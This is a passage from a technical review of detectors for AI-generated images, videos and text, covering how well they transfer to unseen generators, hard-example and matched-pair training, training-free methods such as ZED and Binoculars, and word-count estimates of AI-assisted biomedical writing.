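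Detectors can perform very differently on adaptations of the same model. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a popular version fine-tuned to make its images more photorealistic, using the same prompts, random seeds and settings for both. Most detectors that did well on the original did much worse on the adaptation.

Adding similar generators to the training set can also make a detector worse at detecting other kinds. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, trained a CLIP-based detector on two GANs, then three, then four. Each addition improved detection of other GANs, but performance on diffusion models dropped significantly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detector over-learned the style that GANs have in common. This evidence is thin because it comes from one sequence of three training sets, and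 each new GAN brought its own dataset with different content.

Their proposed remedy is better evidence for this explanation. They added a second network that predicts, from the detector's internal features, which generator made an image and what the image shows. They then trained the detector to separate real from synthetic images while making the second network's predictions fail. When the synthetic training images came from two GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN, this raised average accuracy over 15 generators from 82% to 90%. The improvement suggests that information about particular generators had been hurting detection.

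The results of Park and Owens and of Zhang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Adding a fourth GAN to the training data does little to make a detector learn more than what GANs have in common. Thousands of Stable Diffusion adaptations vary in content, style and image processing, so cues that work for only a few of them become useless, and the remaining cues are more likely to extend to other types of generator. The collections also differed enormously in size. Neither study trained a detector on thousands of GANs and tested it on diffusion models, which would show whether the number of generators alone can make up for a lack of variety.

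### Hard examples from a single generator

Detectors may also fail to transfer because they learn only a small part of what they could from one generator. A diffusion model turns a prompt and some random starting noise into an image. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt and the model (Stable Diffusion 1.4) fixed and changed only the noise. They started from an image that a detector correctly flagged, then repeatedly made small changes to the noise, each calculated to lower the detector's score, until the detector classified the image as real. They succeeded six times for each of 1,000 prompts, often within about ten steps.

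Zhou and colleagues then added the 6,000 images to the training set, labelled as synthetic, and trained a CLIP-based detector further. Its average accuracy on GenImage rose from 79% to 95%. On images from BigGAN, which isn't a diffusion model, it rose from 58% to 97%. They also tried the more common method of altering the pixels of finished images to fool the detector. Training on those images raised the average to 83% at most, so most of the gain came from using images that Stable Diffusion itself could produce.

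The attack by Zhou and colleagues shows that the detectors relied on traces missing from many of the images Stable Diffusion can produce. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned shortcuts tied to the starting noise, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The noise influences much of what appears in an image, so changing it can alter almost any cue.

Cao and colleagues instead changed the generator, adding a small set of trainable weights to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and adjusting them so that its images fooled the detector, with a penalty for differing too much from the original images. Training the detector on these images raised its average balanced accuracy over seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1%. They trained the generator against the detector, as in a generative adversarial network, but did so to improve the detector.

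More data explains only part of the gain. On five of the benchmarks, ordinary images from the same generator and prompts raised balanced accuracy from 62.9% to 67.5%, while the hard examples raised it to 76.0%. Cao and colleagues also collected hard examples from two or three versions of Stable Diffusion, keeping the total number of images the same. The average over all seven benchmarks was 78.9% with two versions and 80.2% with three, only slightly better than with one. Searching a single generator thoroughly therefore helped far more than adding closely related ones.

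Both studies suggest that ordinary training stops too early. If a detector recognises model A's essays by their vocabulary, hard examples act like essays by A without that vocabulary. Training on them forces the detector to find another trait, such as even sentence lengths, which model B may share.

A detector trained on some generators doesn't always learn a trait that identifies images from others. After Cao and colleagues' procedure, a standard network was still at chance on BigGAN, with a balanced accuracy of 49.4%. A larger network with broader prior training, which learned from a different set of Stable Diffusion images, improved from 80.2% to 95.0% on BigGAN. Zhou and colleagues' best detector did much worse on Chameleon, a collection of AI images found online, than on GenImage. On Chameleon, it recognised 90% of the real images but detected only 34% of the synthetic ones.

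### Transfer between language models

Text detectors also transfer well in some tests and badly in others. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, report that the best classifier on MAGE, a dataset with texts from 27 language models, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on texts from models absent from its training data, but only 0.75 on paraphrased texts.

Thorat and Caines suspected that the prompts matter as much as the models. Most earlier datasets were made by just asking a model for a text. For DACTYL, they gave 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, one or more human texts and asked for something new in the same style. They then scored nine existing detectors from 0 to 100 on a strict variant of the AUROC, which counts only thresholds at which a detector catches at least half of the AI texts and flags at most 5% of the human ones. Pangram scored 76, Binoculars 51 and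 the MAGE classifier 4. Their ordinary AUROCs were much closer together, at 0.96, 0.93 and 0.79.

Some language models were easier to detect than others. The average over the nine detectors was 34 for GPT-4o mini but 20 or less for the Gemini and Llama models. DeepSeek-V3 was the third easiest, although it came out in December 2024, two months after one of the detectors that did well on it. Originality AI, which sells a detector, suspects that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on the output of other models such as OpenAI's. If so, a detector can succeed on a new model because it was trained on text from related models.

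Thorat and Caines also trained their own classifiers on DACTYL. All had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on DACTYL's test set, but most did badly on other collections. Under looser limits (catching at least 40% of AI texts and flagging at most 30% of human texts), the best classifier scored as follows.

| Test collection | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| DACTYL | 98.6 |
| Student essays from other sources | 88.9 |
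| BEEMO (AI texts edited by people or models) | 25.7 |
| MAGE | 5.6 |
| AuTexTification (news and reviews, mostly by older models) | 0.9 |

The lowest score is on fairly plain AI text, which one might expect to be the easiest to detect. Thorat and Caines suggest that training on texts written in imitation of an example does not prepare a classifier for texts written without one. But the collections also differ in their language models, topics and human writers, so this table does not isolate the effect of the prompts. Epoch AI's comparison of passages written with and without samples of an author's work is better evidence that prompting matters.

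In another experiment, Thorat and Caines further trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on human texts of one kind, such as product reviews. The original and retrained versions then continued the same human openings with the same settings. For tweets, reviews and abstracts, all nine detectors did worse on the retrained version. Six did worse for news and essays, and only three did worse for creative writing. Someone with modest computing power can therefore make a familiar model's output harder for many detectors to recognize, at least for short texts.

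### Thresholds that do not carry over

Suppose an image detector gives photographs scores between 0.1 and 0.3 and images from its training generator scores above 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two perfectly. Images from a new generator contain only some of the traces the detector learned, so they score between 0.35 and 0.45. They all still score higher than every photograph, so the AUROC is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses them all, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A threshold of 0.32 would catch them, but choosing it requires samples from the new generator.

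Published results often show high average precision alongside much lower accuracy. In Park and Owens' comparison, the RED140 detector had an average precision of 0.93 on GenImage but an accuracy of only 67%. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector called VIB-Net on two diffusion models and used a threshold of 0.5 in all their tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of the training generators, its average precision was 1.00 and its accuracy 99%. On StarGAN, its average precision was still 0.97, but its accuracy fell to 71%. The early success of the ProGAN detector also looks weaker when measured by accuracy. When Park and Owens retested it on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it had an average precision of 0.90 and an accuracy of 71%.

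Training on a wider range of generators also seems to help with placing the threshold. When Park and Owens compared training on 1,000 generators with training on ten, the difference in accuracy was noticeably larger than the difference in average precision. This suggests that the additional generators improved the threshold as well as the ranking.

If a university sets its detector's threshold using student essays, a new chatbot cannot change the false-positive rate, which depends only on the human essays, but it can reduce the share of AI essays that the detector catches. The threshold can still fail if the human essays change. Thorat and Caines simulated a deployment on unfamiliar student essays, many by people learning English. Among classifiers with the usual training, the lowest false-positive rate was 91%. Some of these classifiers would have done better with a different threshold,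 because they had scored well above zero on the same essays in the looser test. Such a score is possible only if some threshold flags at most 30% of the student essays while catching at least 40% of the AI essays. Other classifiers were trained directly to rank AI texts above human ones, with emphasis on low false-positive rates. The best of these flagged 0.66% of the student essays and caught 84% of the AI essays.

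### Known generators and future ones

These experiments measure transfer among existing generators, and the averages depend heavily on which ones the researchers hold out. Cao and colleagues trained a standard network on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on GenImage. Balanced accuracy was 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 97.0% on Wukong, which are both similar to the training generator, but between 50% and 73% on the other five unfamiliar generators. The average is 69% over all seven and 57% without the two similar models.

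Researchers also develop their methods with the same few benchmarks in mind. If they keep the version that does best on the held-out generators, those generators have influenced the detector even though it never trained on them. Park and Owens cite a stricter design by Epstein and colleagues, who trained a detector on generators released up to a certain date and tested it on later ones. This imitates real use, except that the researchers already have the later generators.

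Testing on held-out generators cannot show how a detector will do on a type of generator that nobody has invented yet. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on StyleGAN2, which appeared after they had first written up their results, and the detector worked on it without changes. But StyleGAN2 was another GAN, so the test did not show whether the detector would work on diffusion models.

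## Training on matched pairs, or on real examples only

Training on more generators makes a detector better at catching unfamiliar ones, but nobody can collect images from a generator that does not exist yet. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the training examples themselves. One approach is to match each synthetic item to a real one in everything except the generator's trace, so that the trace is the only difference the detector can learn. Another is to train only on real items, so that the detector cannot overfit to any generator's fingerprint.

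### A shortcut in the resizing step

Researchers adopted exact matching of images partly because of a flaw in a well-known detector, which Riccardo Corvi and others built in 2022 to catch images from latent diffusion models. Such a model contains an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and the decoder turns a grid back into an image. The model removes noise from the grid before decoding it.

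The synthetic images used to train the Corvi detector all measured 256 by 256 pixels. About half of the real photographs were the same size, but most of the others were larger, often 640 by 480. To make the detector insensitive to resizing, the training software cut a random piece out of each image, covering 8% to 100% of it, and resized the piece to 256 by 256. Only pieces of the larger photographs ever needed shrinking, so signs of shrinking appeared only in real images, and the detector could use them as a shortcut.

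Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, showed that resizing an image can change whether a detector classifies it as synthetic. They took 500 photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images, all 512 pixels wide, and resized them to widths between 128 and 1,024. Shrinking the synthetic images even a little drastically lowered the Corvi detector's scores for them, and enlarging the photographs made them look more synthetic to the detector. Another detector, built on CLIP, had the same weakness. When its test images were shrunk to 256 pixels, the share of real images it recognised rose from 54% to 84%, but the share of Stable Diffusion images it caught fell from 70% to 30%.

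### Photographs paired with their own copies

Rajan and colleagues removed the shortcut by making the synthetic class out of the real one. They passed each photograph through the encoder and then the decoder, skipping the noise removal in between. This produces a copy with the same dimensions and scene that looks almost identical to the photograph. They labelled the copies synthetic and trained a network to tell them from the originals. Everything a latent diffusion model produces passes through the decoder last, so the copies should share the decoder's trace with generated images, even though they are not generated in the usual sense. Making the copies took about a tenth of the computation needed to generate new images.

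To isolate the effect of the data, they used the same 179,257 photographs, kind of network and training recipe as the Corvi detector. In one version, each photograph and its copy were in the same training batch, cropped in the same place. The test set had 3,000 real images and 3,000 from each of six sources of generated images. On unprocessed images, the Corvi detector did well except on Playground, a model with a much larger noise-removing network. It detected 82% of Playground's images, while the batch-matched version detected 99%. The gap widened when they compressed, blurred, recoloured and resized the test images at random. The figures below are the percentages of processed images that each detector classified correctly.

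| | Corvi detector | Trained on copies | Trained on copies, matched within batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 98.4 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 77.8 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| Midjourney | 50.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 |
| Kandinsky | 59.2 | 64.9 | 68.6 |
| Playground | 24.3 | 61.3 | 76.4 |
| PixArt-α | 64.4 | 84.4 | 86.1 |
| Latent consistency model | 58.3 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

All three detectors had trained on compressed and blurred images, so compression and blurring cannot explain the difference. The choice of network cannot explain it either, because copies gave better results than the Corvi data with each of the six networks Rajan and colleagues tried. Training on matched pairs also takes less data. With only 1,000 images per class and a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector trained on copies caught 83% of synthetic images, while one trained on the Corvi data caught 47%.

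The method did much worse on FLUX, whose autoencoder stores 16 numbers at each grid position, compared with four in most versions of Stable Diffusion. The batch-matched detector caught 26% of FLUX images, still more than the Corvi detector's 3%.

### Computer-drawn textures

If only the difference between a picture and its copy matters, the pictures could show anything. Rajan and colleagues tested this with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs. They used the patterns as the real class and copies made with Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder as the fake class. The network had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, but its detector training included no photographs and no fully generated images. It still caught at least 98% of the unprocessed images from each of the six sources.

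The texture-trained detector wrongly flagged 15% of real images, compared with 0.1% for the Corvi detector, even though Rajan and colleagues had set its threshold using ordinary photographs. On processed images, it caught 53% of Playground images and the Corvi detector caught 24%, but it also flagged 25% of real images and the Corvi detector flagged 2%. These figures don't show which detector separates the classes better, because a detector that flags more of everything will catch more synthetic images. The experiment does show that a network can learn a decoder's trace without photographs, but to keep false alarms low, it probably still has to learn how much real photographs vary.

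### Differences that copying leaves behind

A copy still differs from its original. For example, some of the photographs had traces of WebP compression that did not fully carry over to their copies, and the detector came to associate those traces with real images. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found a more general difference. Copies have more fine detail than the photographs, because JPEG compression removes much of it and the decoder puts it back. An existing detector that relies on frequencies flagged 93% of copies as synthetic, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues erased the copies' highest frequencies. A detector trained on such pairs could learn to treat rich detail as a sign that an image is synthetic, and then miss compressed generated images.

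Their method, Dual Data Alignment, adds two steps after the copying. First, it replaces the copy's highest frequencies with the photograph's. Then it blends the two images pixel by pixel:

blend = r × photograph + (1 − r) × copy

where r is a random number between zero and a fixed maximum. If a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 110 in the copy, r = 0.3 gives 107. The blend counts as synthetic, so the detector has to learn to recognise a weakened trace.

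Chen and colleagues trained a detector on photographs from a single collection and altered copies of them. The detector improved on earlier ones by 12.4 percentage points on GenImage, 9.8 on Synthbuster and 17.7 on EvalGEN, a new test set that includes FLUX and several generators that are not diffusion models. The EvalGEN figure is the least informative, because that set contains no real images and a detector could get a perfect score by labelling every image as generated.

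Another problem with generating images from prompts is that their content differs from that of real images. *DinoLizer* (2025) attributes this to prompts too short to describe a natural image realistically. A plain copy of a photograph avoids the problem but contains no trace of the noise removal. B-Free, introduced in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), is a compromise. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion designed to fill in missing parts of a picture. The model regenerates the whole image, noise removal included, but uses the photograph as a guide, so the result shows nearly the same scene. In other training images, B-Free replaces one object with another from the same category or a different one, and some of these images keep the original background. On average, the regenerated images carry traces at lower frequencies than plain copies.

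Chen and colleagues object that this kind of regeneration can change the main object in the picture, so that the pair no longer matches. Running more of the generator leaves more of its traces in the synthetic image, but also makes the image less like the photograph.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, accept that B-Free and Dual Data Alignment suppress the known shortcuts but argue that detectors still find unknown ones. One detector's training loss became low within about 100 steps, which they take as a sign of shortcut learning. This is weak evidence, because a true trace of generation can be just as easy to learn. They also found that adding a little random noise to the network's internal features during training improved detection of unfamiliar generators, which is better evidence. It suggests that the network had relied on a fragile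 cue, but that cue may still have been related to generation.

### Copies of videos

Video compression makes detection harder because it destroys much of the fine detail where generators leave their clearest traces. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing What Matters* that compression also adds strong horizontal and vertical patterns to both real and synthetic videos. Traces of generation in diagonal patterns of medium to high frequency survived compression better, and they appeared in videos from several kinds of generator.

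Corvi and colleagues trained on videos from one generator, Pyramid Flow, and on copies of real videos made with its autoencoder. They split the frames of the synthetic videos into 16 bands by frequency and direction. During training, they replaced various low-frequency, horizontal and vertical bands with those of the matching real video. They never replaced the diagonal bands, where the useful traces survive, so the detector could rely only on those. Dual Data Alignment does nearly the reverse, taking the highest frequencies from the real image and the rest from the copy. Both methods remove the frequencies that their designers consider misleading, and they were designed with different kinds of compression in mind.

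An experiment on four other video generators separates the effects of the two steps.

| Training data | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos and Pyramid Flow videos | 0.947 | 71.0% |
| The same, plus copies | 0.976 | 88.2% |
| The same, plus copies and band replacement | 0.987 | 91.8% |

The first detector already ranked videos well, so the copies mainly helped by moving the scores of unfamiliar synthetic videos to the right side of the threshold. The final detector averaged 94.3% balanced accuracy over 15 generators. The best of six rival detectors reached 85.2% after Corvi and colleagues retrained it on Pyramid Flow videos.

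Differences in accuracy between detectors also depend on the networks they use. *DinoLizer* notes that B-Free, Dual Data Alignment and the video method all start from DINOv2, a large image network trained on unlabelled pictures. When Corvi and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with CLIP and kept the training data the same, balanced accuracy on the four generators fell from 91.8% to 81.5%. The table above is better evidence for matched pairs than the comparison with rival detectors, because every row uses the same network.

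### How specific a decoder's trace is

A detector trained on copies made with one autoencoder might learn to recognize only that autoencoder's trace. Duan repeated the procedure of Rajan and colleagues with the autoencoders of three generators in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (December 2025), and tested each detector on 1,000 images from each generator. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector classified correctly.

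| Copies made with the autoencoder of | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | FLUX | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 97.3 | 16.8 | 35.3 | 92.1 |
| SDXL | 92.8 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 94.4 |
| FLUX | 57.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Original study (released detector) | 99.9 | 39.8 | 25.6 | 87.9 |

Duan concludes that such detectors work for the autoencoder they were trained on and struggle with others. The figures mostly support this. The released detector's 25.6% on FLUX almost exactly matches the original result. The SDXL detector is an exception, because it caught more images from Stable Diffusion 2 than from SDXL.

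A later study, *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026), offers a possible explanation. It measured how much an image changes when it passes through an autoencoder. An image that came out of the same decoder hardly changes, while a photograph changes noticeably. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real images, this test caught 94% to 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used each generator's exact decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used near-identical versions of those decoders. One SDXL image changed three times as much under version 0.9 of SDXL's autoencoder as under version 1.0. If Duan made the SDXL copies with one version and the test images came from the other, a detection rate of 61% would not be surprising. Pandey identified the matching SDXL version only after seeing the results, so the SDXL figure is less reliable than the others.

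Pandey's test involves no training, whereas a trained detector can learn traces that several decoders share. The batch-matched detector of Rajan and colleagues caught nearly all unprocessed images from Kandinsky, whose decoder has a different design. It also caught 99% of images from Playground, which is built on SDXL, but only 40% of Duan's SDXL images. The Playground and SDXL images may have been processed differently before the tests, and processing can matter as much as the decoder. One of Duan's detectors caught 99% of Stable Diffusion images, but only 3% of them after JPEG compression.

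Pandey also trained a small network on 5,000 photographs and their copies. The copies are slightly smoother than the originals, so Pandey added blurred versions of the photographs, labelled real, to stop the network from treating smoothness as a sign of generation. Without these blurred versions, the detector wrongly flagged between 13% and 40% of degraded photographs as generated. The detector trained with them caught 87.5% of the synthetic images in GenImage, about two percentage points more than a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. But it lost 19 to 27 points when the test images were resized and recompressed once, or mildly blurred, while the detector trained on generated images lost at most eight. Matched pairs teach a detector to look for a very specific trace, which ordinary handling of an image can erase.

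### Synthetic mirrors for text

Text has no equivalent of the autoencoder. A language model's word-for-word copy of an essay contains no trace of the model, while a rewrite differs from the original in many other ways too. A synthetic mirror, written to the same title and length as a human original, is therefore a much looser match than an autoencoder's copy of a photograph. Emi and Spero make the match closer where they can. For a customer review, their prompt gives the business's name, the star rating and the length. Other prompts include the opening sentences of the original and ask the model to continue.

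Generating an AI counterpart for each of the 28 million human documents would have been far too expensive. It would also have been wasteful, because accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples of each kind of text and did not rise above 98% even with 100,000.

Emi and Spero therefore retrain on wrongly flagged human documents and their mirrors, a technique called hard-negative mining. The first network trains on 360,000 human and synthetic texts. Each round then adds as many as 10,000 wrongly flagged documents from each kind of text, with their mirrors, until results stop improving.

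The mirrors prevent the next network from learning a new shortcut. Suppose the first network wrongly flags many lab reports because their language is formulaic. If the builders added only those reports to the training data, labelled human, the next network could learn that lab reports are always human and would miss any that a chatbot wrote. If they also add a mirror of each report to the synthetic class, the network has to learn some other difference between human and synthetic text.

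The false-positive rate also fell on kinds of text that the search had not covered. It fell from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles, which the search covered, and from 6.60% to zero on emails, which neither network had trained on, although Emi and Spero report 0.8% in another test of a detector trained without emails. They had too few student essays to search. In their table, the rate on essays falls from 0.75% to 0.04%, but they describe performance on student writing as unchanged, so it is unclear how much a university would gain.

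Hard-negative mining is also unusually sensitive to machine-written text among the supposedly human documents. Suppose 0.1% of those documents are machine-written, and the first network flags 95% of them and 2.29% of the truly human ones. Machine text makes up about 4% of the flagged documents, 40 times its share of the whole collection. If a later network flags only 0.02% of the truly human documents and still flags 95% of the machine text, that share rises to over 80%. The builders would then label chatbot text as human and add it to the training set because the detector had correctly flagged it. The method therefore depends on Emi and Spero's decision to use only documents from 2021 and earlier.

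### Results for the current version

Glickenhaus and colleagues report error rates of 0.0041% on human text and 0.34% on AI text for Pangram's July 2026 version. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports the claim that it catches 98.83% of texts disguised by 13 "humanizer" programs. All of these figures come from Pangram itself.

Outside tests support the low false-positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages (0.01%) from a period when machine text should have been very rare. Two pages are too few to tell whether the rate differs from the company's figure. Desai and colleagues found no false positives with the slightly newer Pangram 4.1.

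Detection rates were lower outside the company's own tests. Pangram 4.1 missed 3.3% of the fully AI-written documents that Desai and colleagues gave it, about ten times the rate the company reports for Pangram 4. Pangram 4 caught 71% of a collection of AI texts in languages other than English. One would expect this pattern from the training method, which searches millions of human documents for false alarms but has no comparable supply of AI text to search for misses.

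Detectors trained on matched pairs still need varied synthetic data. *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs* (2026), a forum post, reproduces a research paper's test results, in which an earlier Pangram model caught all ordinary AI texts but only 73% of humanized ones. A version in which Pangram had targeted humanizers caught 94% of the humanized texts.

### A detector built on a model of photographs

A detector that learns only from real items looks for anything that doesn't fit them. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, built one from a lossless image compressor, which stores an image in less space without changing any pixel. The compressor predicts each pixel and gives short codes to likely values and long codes to unlikely ones. It learned from about 338,000 photographs, so it should predict other photographs well and generated images less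 well.

The detector, ZED, first shrinks the image by averaging blocks of four pixels. A network then uses the smaller image to estimate the probability of each possible value for every pixel of the larger one. A pixel's surprisal, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the network assigned to its actual value. Surprisal depends partly on the image's content, because a photograph of a crowd is harder to predict than one of a blue sky. ZED corrects for this by subtracting the average surprisal expected under the network's own probabilities.

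Suppose the network gives a pixel a 50% chance of having the value 100, and a 25% chance each of 99 and 101. Encoding 100 then takes one bit and encoding 99 or 101 takes two, so the expected length is 1.5 bits. Real pixels that follow these probabilities will average 1.5 bits, for a gap of zero. If a generator produces 100 only a quarter of the time in such places, and 99 or 101 otherwise, the average is 1.75 bits and the gap is +0.25. If it always produces 100, the average is one bit and the gap is −0.5.

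Cozzolino and colleagues expected positive gaps, but images from GLIDE, an early diffusion model, had negative ones. The gap distinguished GLIDE images from photographs in the RAISE collection with an AUROC of only 0.23. Using only the size of the gap raised this to 0.89, but lowered the AUROC for another diffusion model, DDPM, from 0.77 to 0.25. The best of the four scores they tried compares the gaps at two resolutions and ignores the sign of the difference. It averaged 0.90 over 30 test sets, about the same as the best trained detector in the comparison, the Corvi detector, which averaged 0.89.

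That is a strong result for a system trained on no synthetic images. But synthetic images did influence its design, since Cozzolino and colleagues decided to ignore the sign after seeing how GLIDE images behaved. The compressor worked well when the real test images came from the LAION collection but badly when they came from ImageNet. A system trained only on real images cannot reliably distinguish synthetic images from unusual photographs. Cozzolino and colleagues also warn that heavy compression or resizing, both common on the web, may make this system's statistics unreliable.

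### Predictability as evidence of machine text

In text detectors based on likelihood, a good fit to the model suggests machine generation, whereas in ZED a poor fit does, because the text detector's model is itself a generator. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, so it tends to assign high probability to its own output. Cozzolino and colleagues explain that a detector can run a text through a language model and add up the negative log of the probability the model gave each token, with a low total suggesting machine text.

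Unusual prompts can mislead a detector that relies on raw predictability. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about an octopus that teaches chess, the story will contain surprising words, and a detector without access to the prompt may classify the story as human-written. Binoculars corrects for this with a second language model. It measures how surprising the text is to one model, then divides that by how surprising the two models' predictions are to each other at the same points. If the octopus story averages four bits of surprise per token and the models' predictions average five, the ratio is 0.8, which points to a machine. A person's story on the same subject might average 5.5 bits, for a ratio of 1.1.

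This correction does not help with text that language models have memorised. Emi and Spero, whose company sells a competing product, note that likelihood methods tend to flag famous human documents such as the Declaration of Independence, because they appear so often in the models' training data. Humanizers also make detection harder, because they disguise AI text by replacing predictable wording, which is the only evidence Binoculars uses. In the results reproduced in *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs*, Binoculars caught 94% of ordinary AI texts but only 30% after a humanizer had rewritten them.

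### Scores that change direction

Every training-free detector depends on an assumption about whether a higher score indicates a real or a generated image. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors*, checked this assumption for two methods on 800 photographs and 700 generated images, 100 from each of seven generators.

One method, modelled on the RIGID detector, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the image's DINOv2 representation changes. It assumes that the representations of generated images change more than those of photographs. The table shows the method's AUROC for four of the generators at three noise levels, with pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

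| Noise level | BigGAN | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Wukong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

At a noise level of 0.05, the method is excellent on BigGAN but worse than guessing on Stable Diffusion, with an AUROC of 0.15. Stable Diffusion images changed less than photographs at that level. Zhou and Wang suggest that this is because the generated images are locally smooth, though they haven't proved it. It was not a programming error, which would have reversed the score for all generators. Reversing the score for Stable Diffusion would give an AUROC of 0.85, but only someone with labelled images from that generator would know to reverse it.

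The second method, modelled on AEROBLADE, resembles Pandey's test. It passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and treats a small change as a sign that the image was generated. The results depended heavily on how Zhou and Wang implemented it. Using a different network to compare the image with the autoencoder's output raised the overall AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83. With that network, resizing the images first raised the AUROC for BigGAN from 0.53 to 0.91 but lowered it for Midjourney from 0.99 to 0.83.

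Zhou and Wang were surprised that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was not the easiest generator for this method to detect, because the test used an autoencoder from the same family. However, that autoencoder had a later, fine-tuned decoder instead of the original one. This may explain the result, as Pandey's results suggest that using a near-identical version can lose most of the signal. With only 100 images per generator, small differences mean little, but a fall from 0.93 to 0.41 is far too large to be chance.

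When the two methods' scores were averaged, even the best combination did slightly worse than the better method alone, because the noise test pushed the average in the wrong direction for Stable Diffusion and Wukong.

### What these detectors still need from generators

Detectors that use no synthetic training data can still depend on generative models. Binoculars measures text with two language models, and AEROBLADE measures images with a generator's own autoencoder. ZED's compressor is also a generative model, in the sense that it assigns a probability to every possible pixel value. The noise test is an exception because it uses DINOv2, which does not generate images. A detector that measures content with a generator can become outdated, much as a trained detector does. Pandey's exact decoders caught nearly everything, but a small update to a generator's decoder would make the old decoder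 a poor test.

Pandey set every threshold using only photographs. That is enough to control false alarms, but it does not show whether synthetic images will score higher than photographs. Zhou and Wang therefore recommend using labelled synthetic images to check the direction of a score on each family of generators before using it. Pandey also used labelled synthetic images, 40 from each GenImage generator and 150 from the web, to decide which layers of the network to read.

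## Synthetic material in the data labelled human

All the detectors described so far, including those trained only on real items, are trained on the assumption that the items labelled real are real. How safe this assumption is depends on how much synthetic material recent "human" collections contain. Researchers have estimated the amount mainly by counting words that suddenly became popular after ChatGPT appeared, or by running a detector over the collection.

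### Estimates from word counts

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those studies compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For each word, they projected the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the projection with the share of 2024 abstracts that contained the word. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If language models caused the whole excess, at least 5.2% of 2024 abstracts were written with their help.

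Combining words raises this minimum, because an abstract without "potential" may contain "delves". The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected, and the share with at least one of ten common ones, such as "crucial" and "insights", was 13.4 points higher. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two differences and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

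The kinds of words that became unusually common support their explanation. During the pandemic, the excess words mostly related to content, such as "remdesivir", while those in 2024 almost all related to style. But the method cannot show whether a model wrote "delves" or a person picked the word up from reading AI text.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed that such a minimum can be far below the true share. For any word or set of words,

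share of texts with AI help = (observed − human) / (AI − human)

where "observed" is the share of all texts that contain the word, and "human" and "AI" are the shares among texts written without and with AI help. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the share with AI help would be 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. If only two-thirds of them did, it would be about 50%.

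Nobody knows how often AI-assisted texts use any single word, so Holzwarth and colleagues used sets of words so large that nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one. In simulations where they knew the true share of AI-assisted texts, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of it. They then applied the method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers.

| Share with signs of AI help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
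|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A survey by the publisher Wiley found that over 70% of responding researchers used language models for help with writing in mid-2025. This makes the high figures more believable, because the survey didn't rely on word counts or a detector.

A paper counts toward the 89% if even one section was edited with AI, and the edits may be light, so the figure does not mean that models wrote 89% of these papers. Detectors usually learn from passages, for which the shares are lower. Among random 255-word passages from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI help in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. The share of passages that a model wrote outright must be lower still, but it can't be measured from word counts. Word counts also can't identify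 which texts had AI help, so a builder can use them to estimate how much of an archive is affected but not to find and remove the affected texts.

### Estimates from detectors

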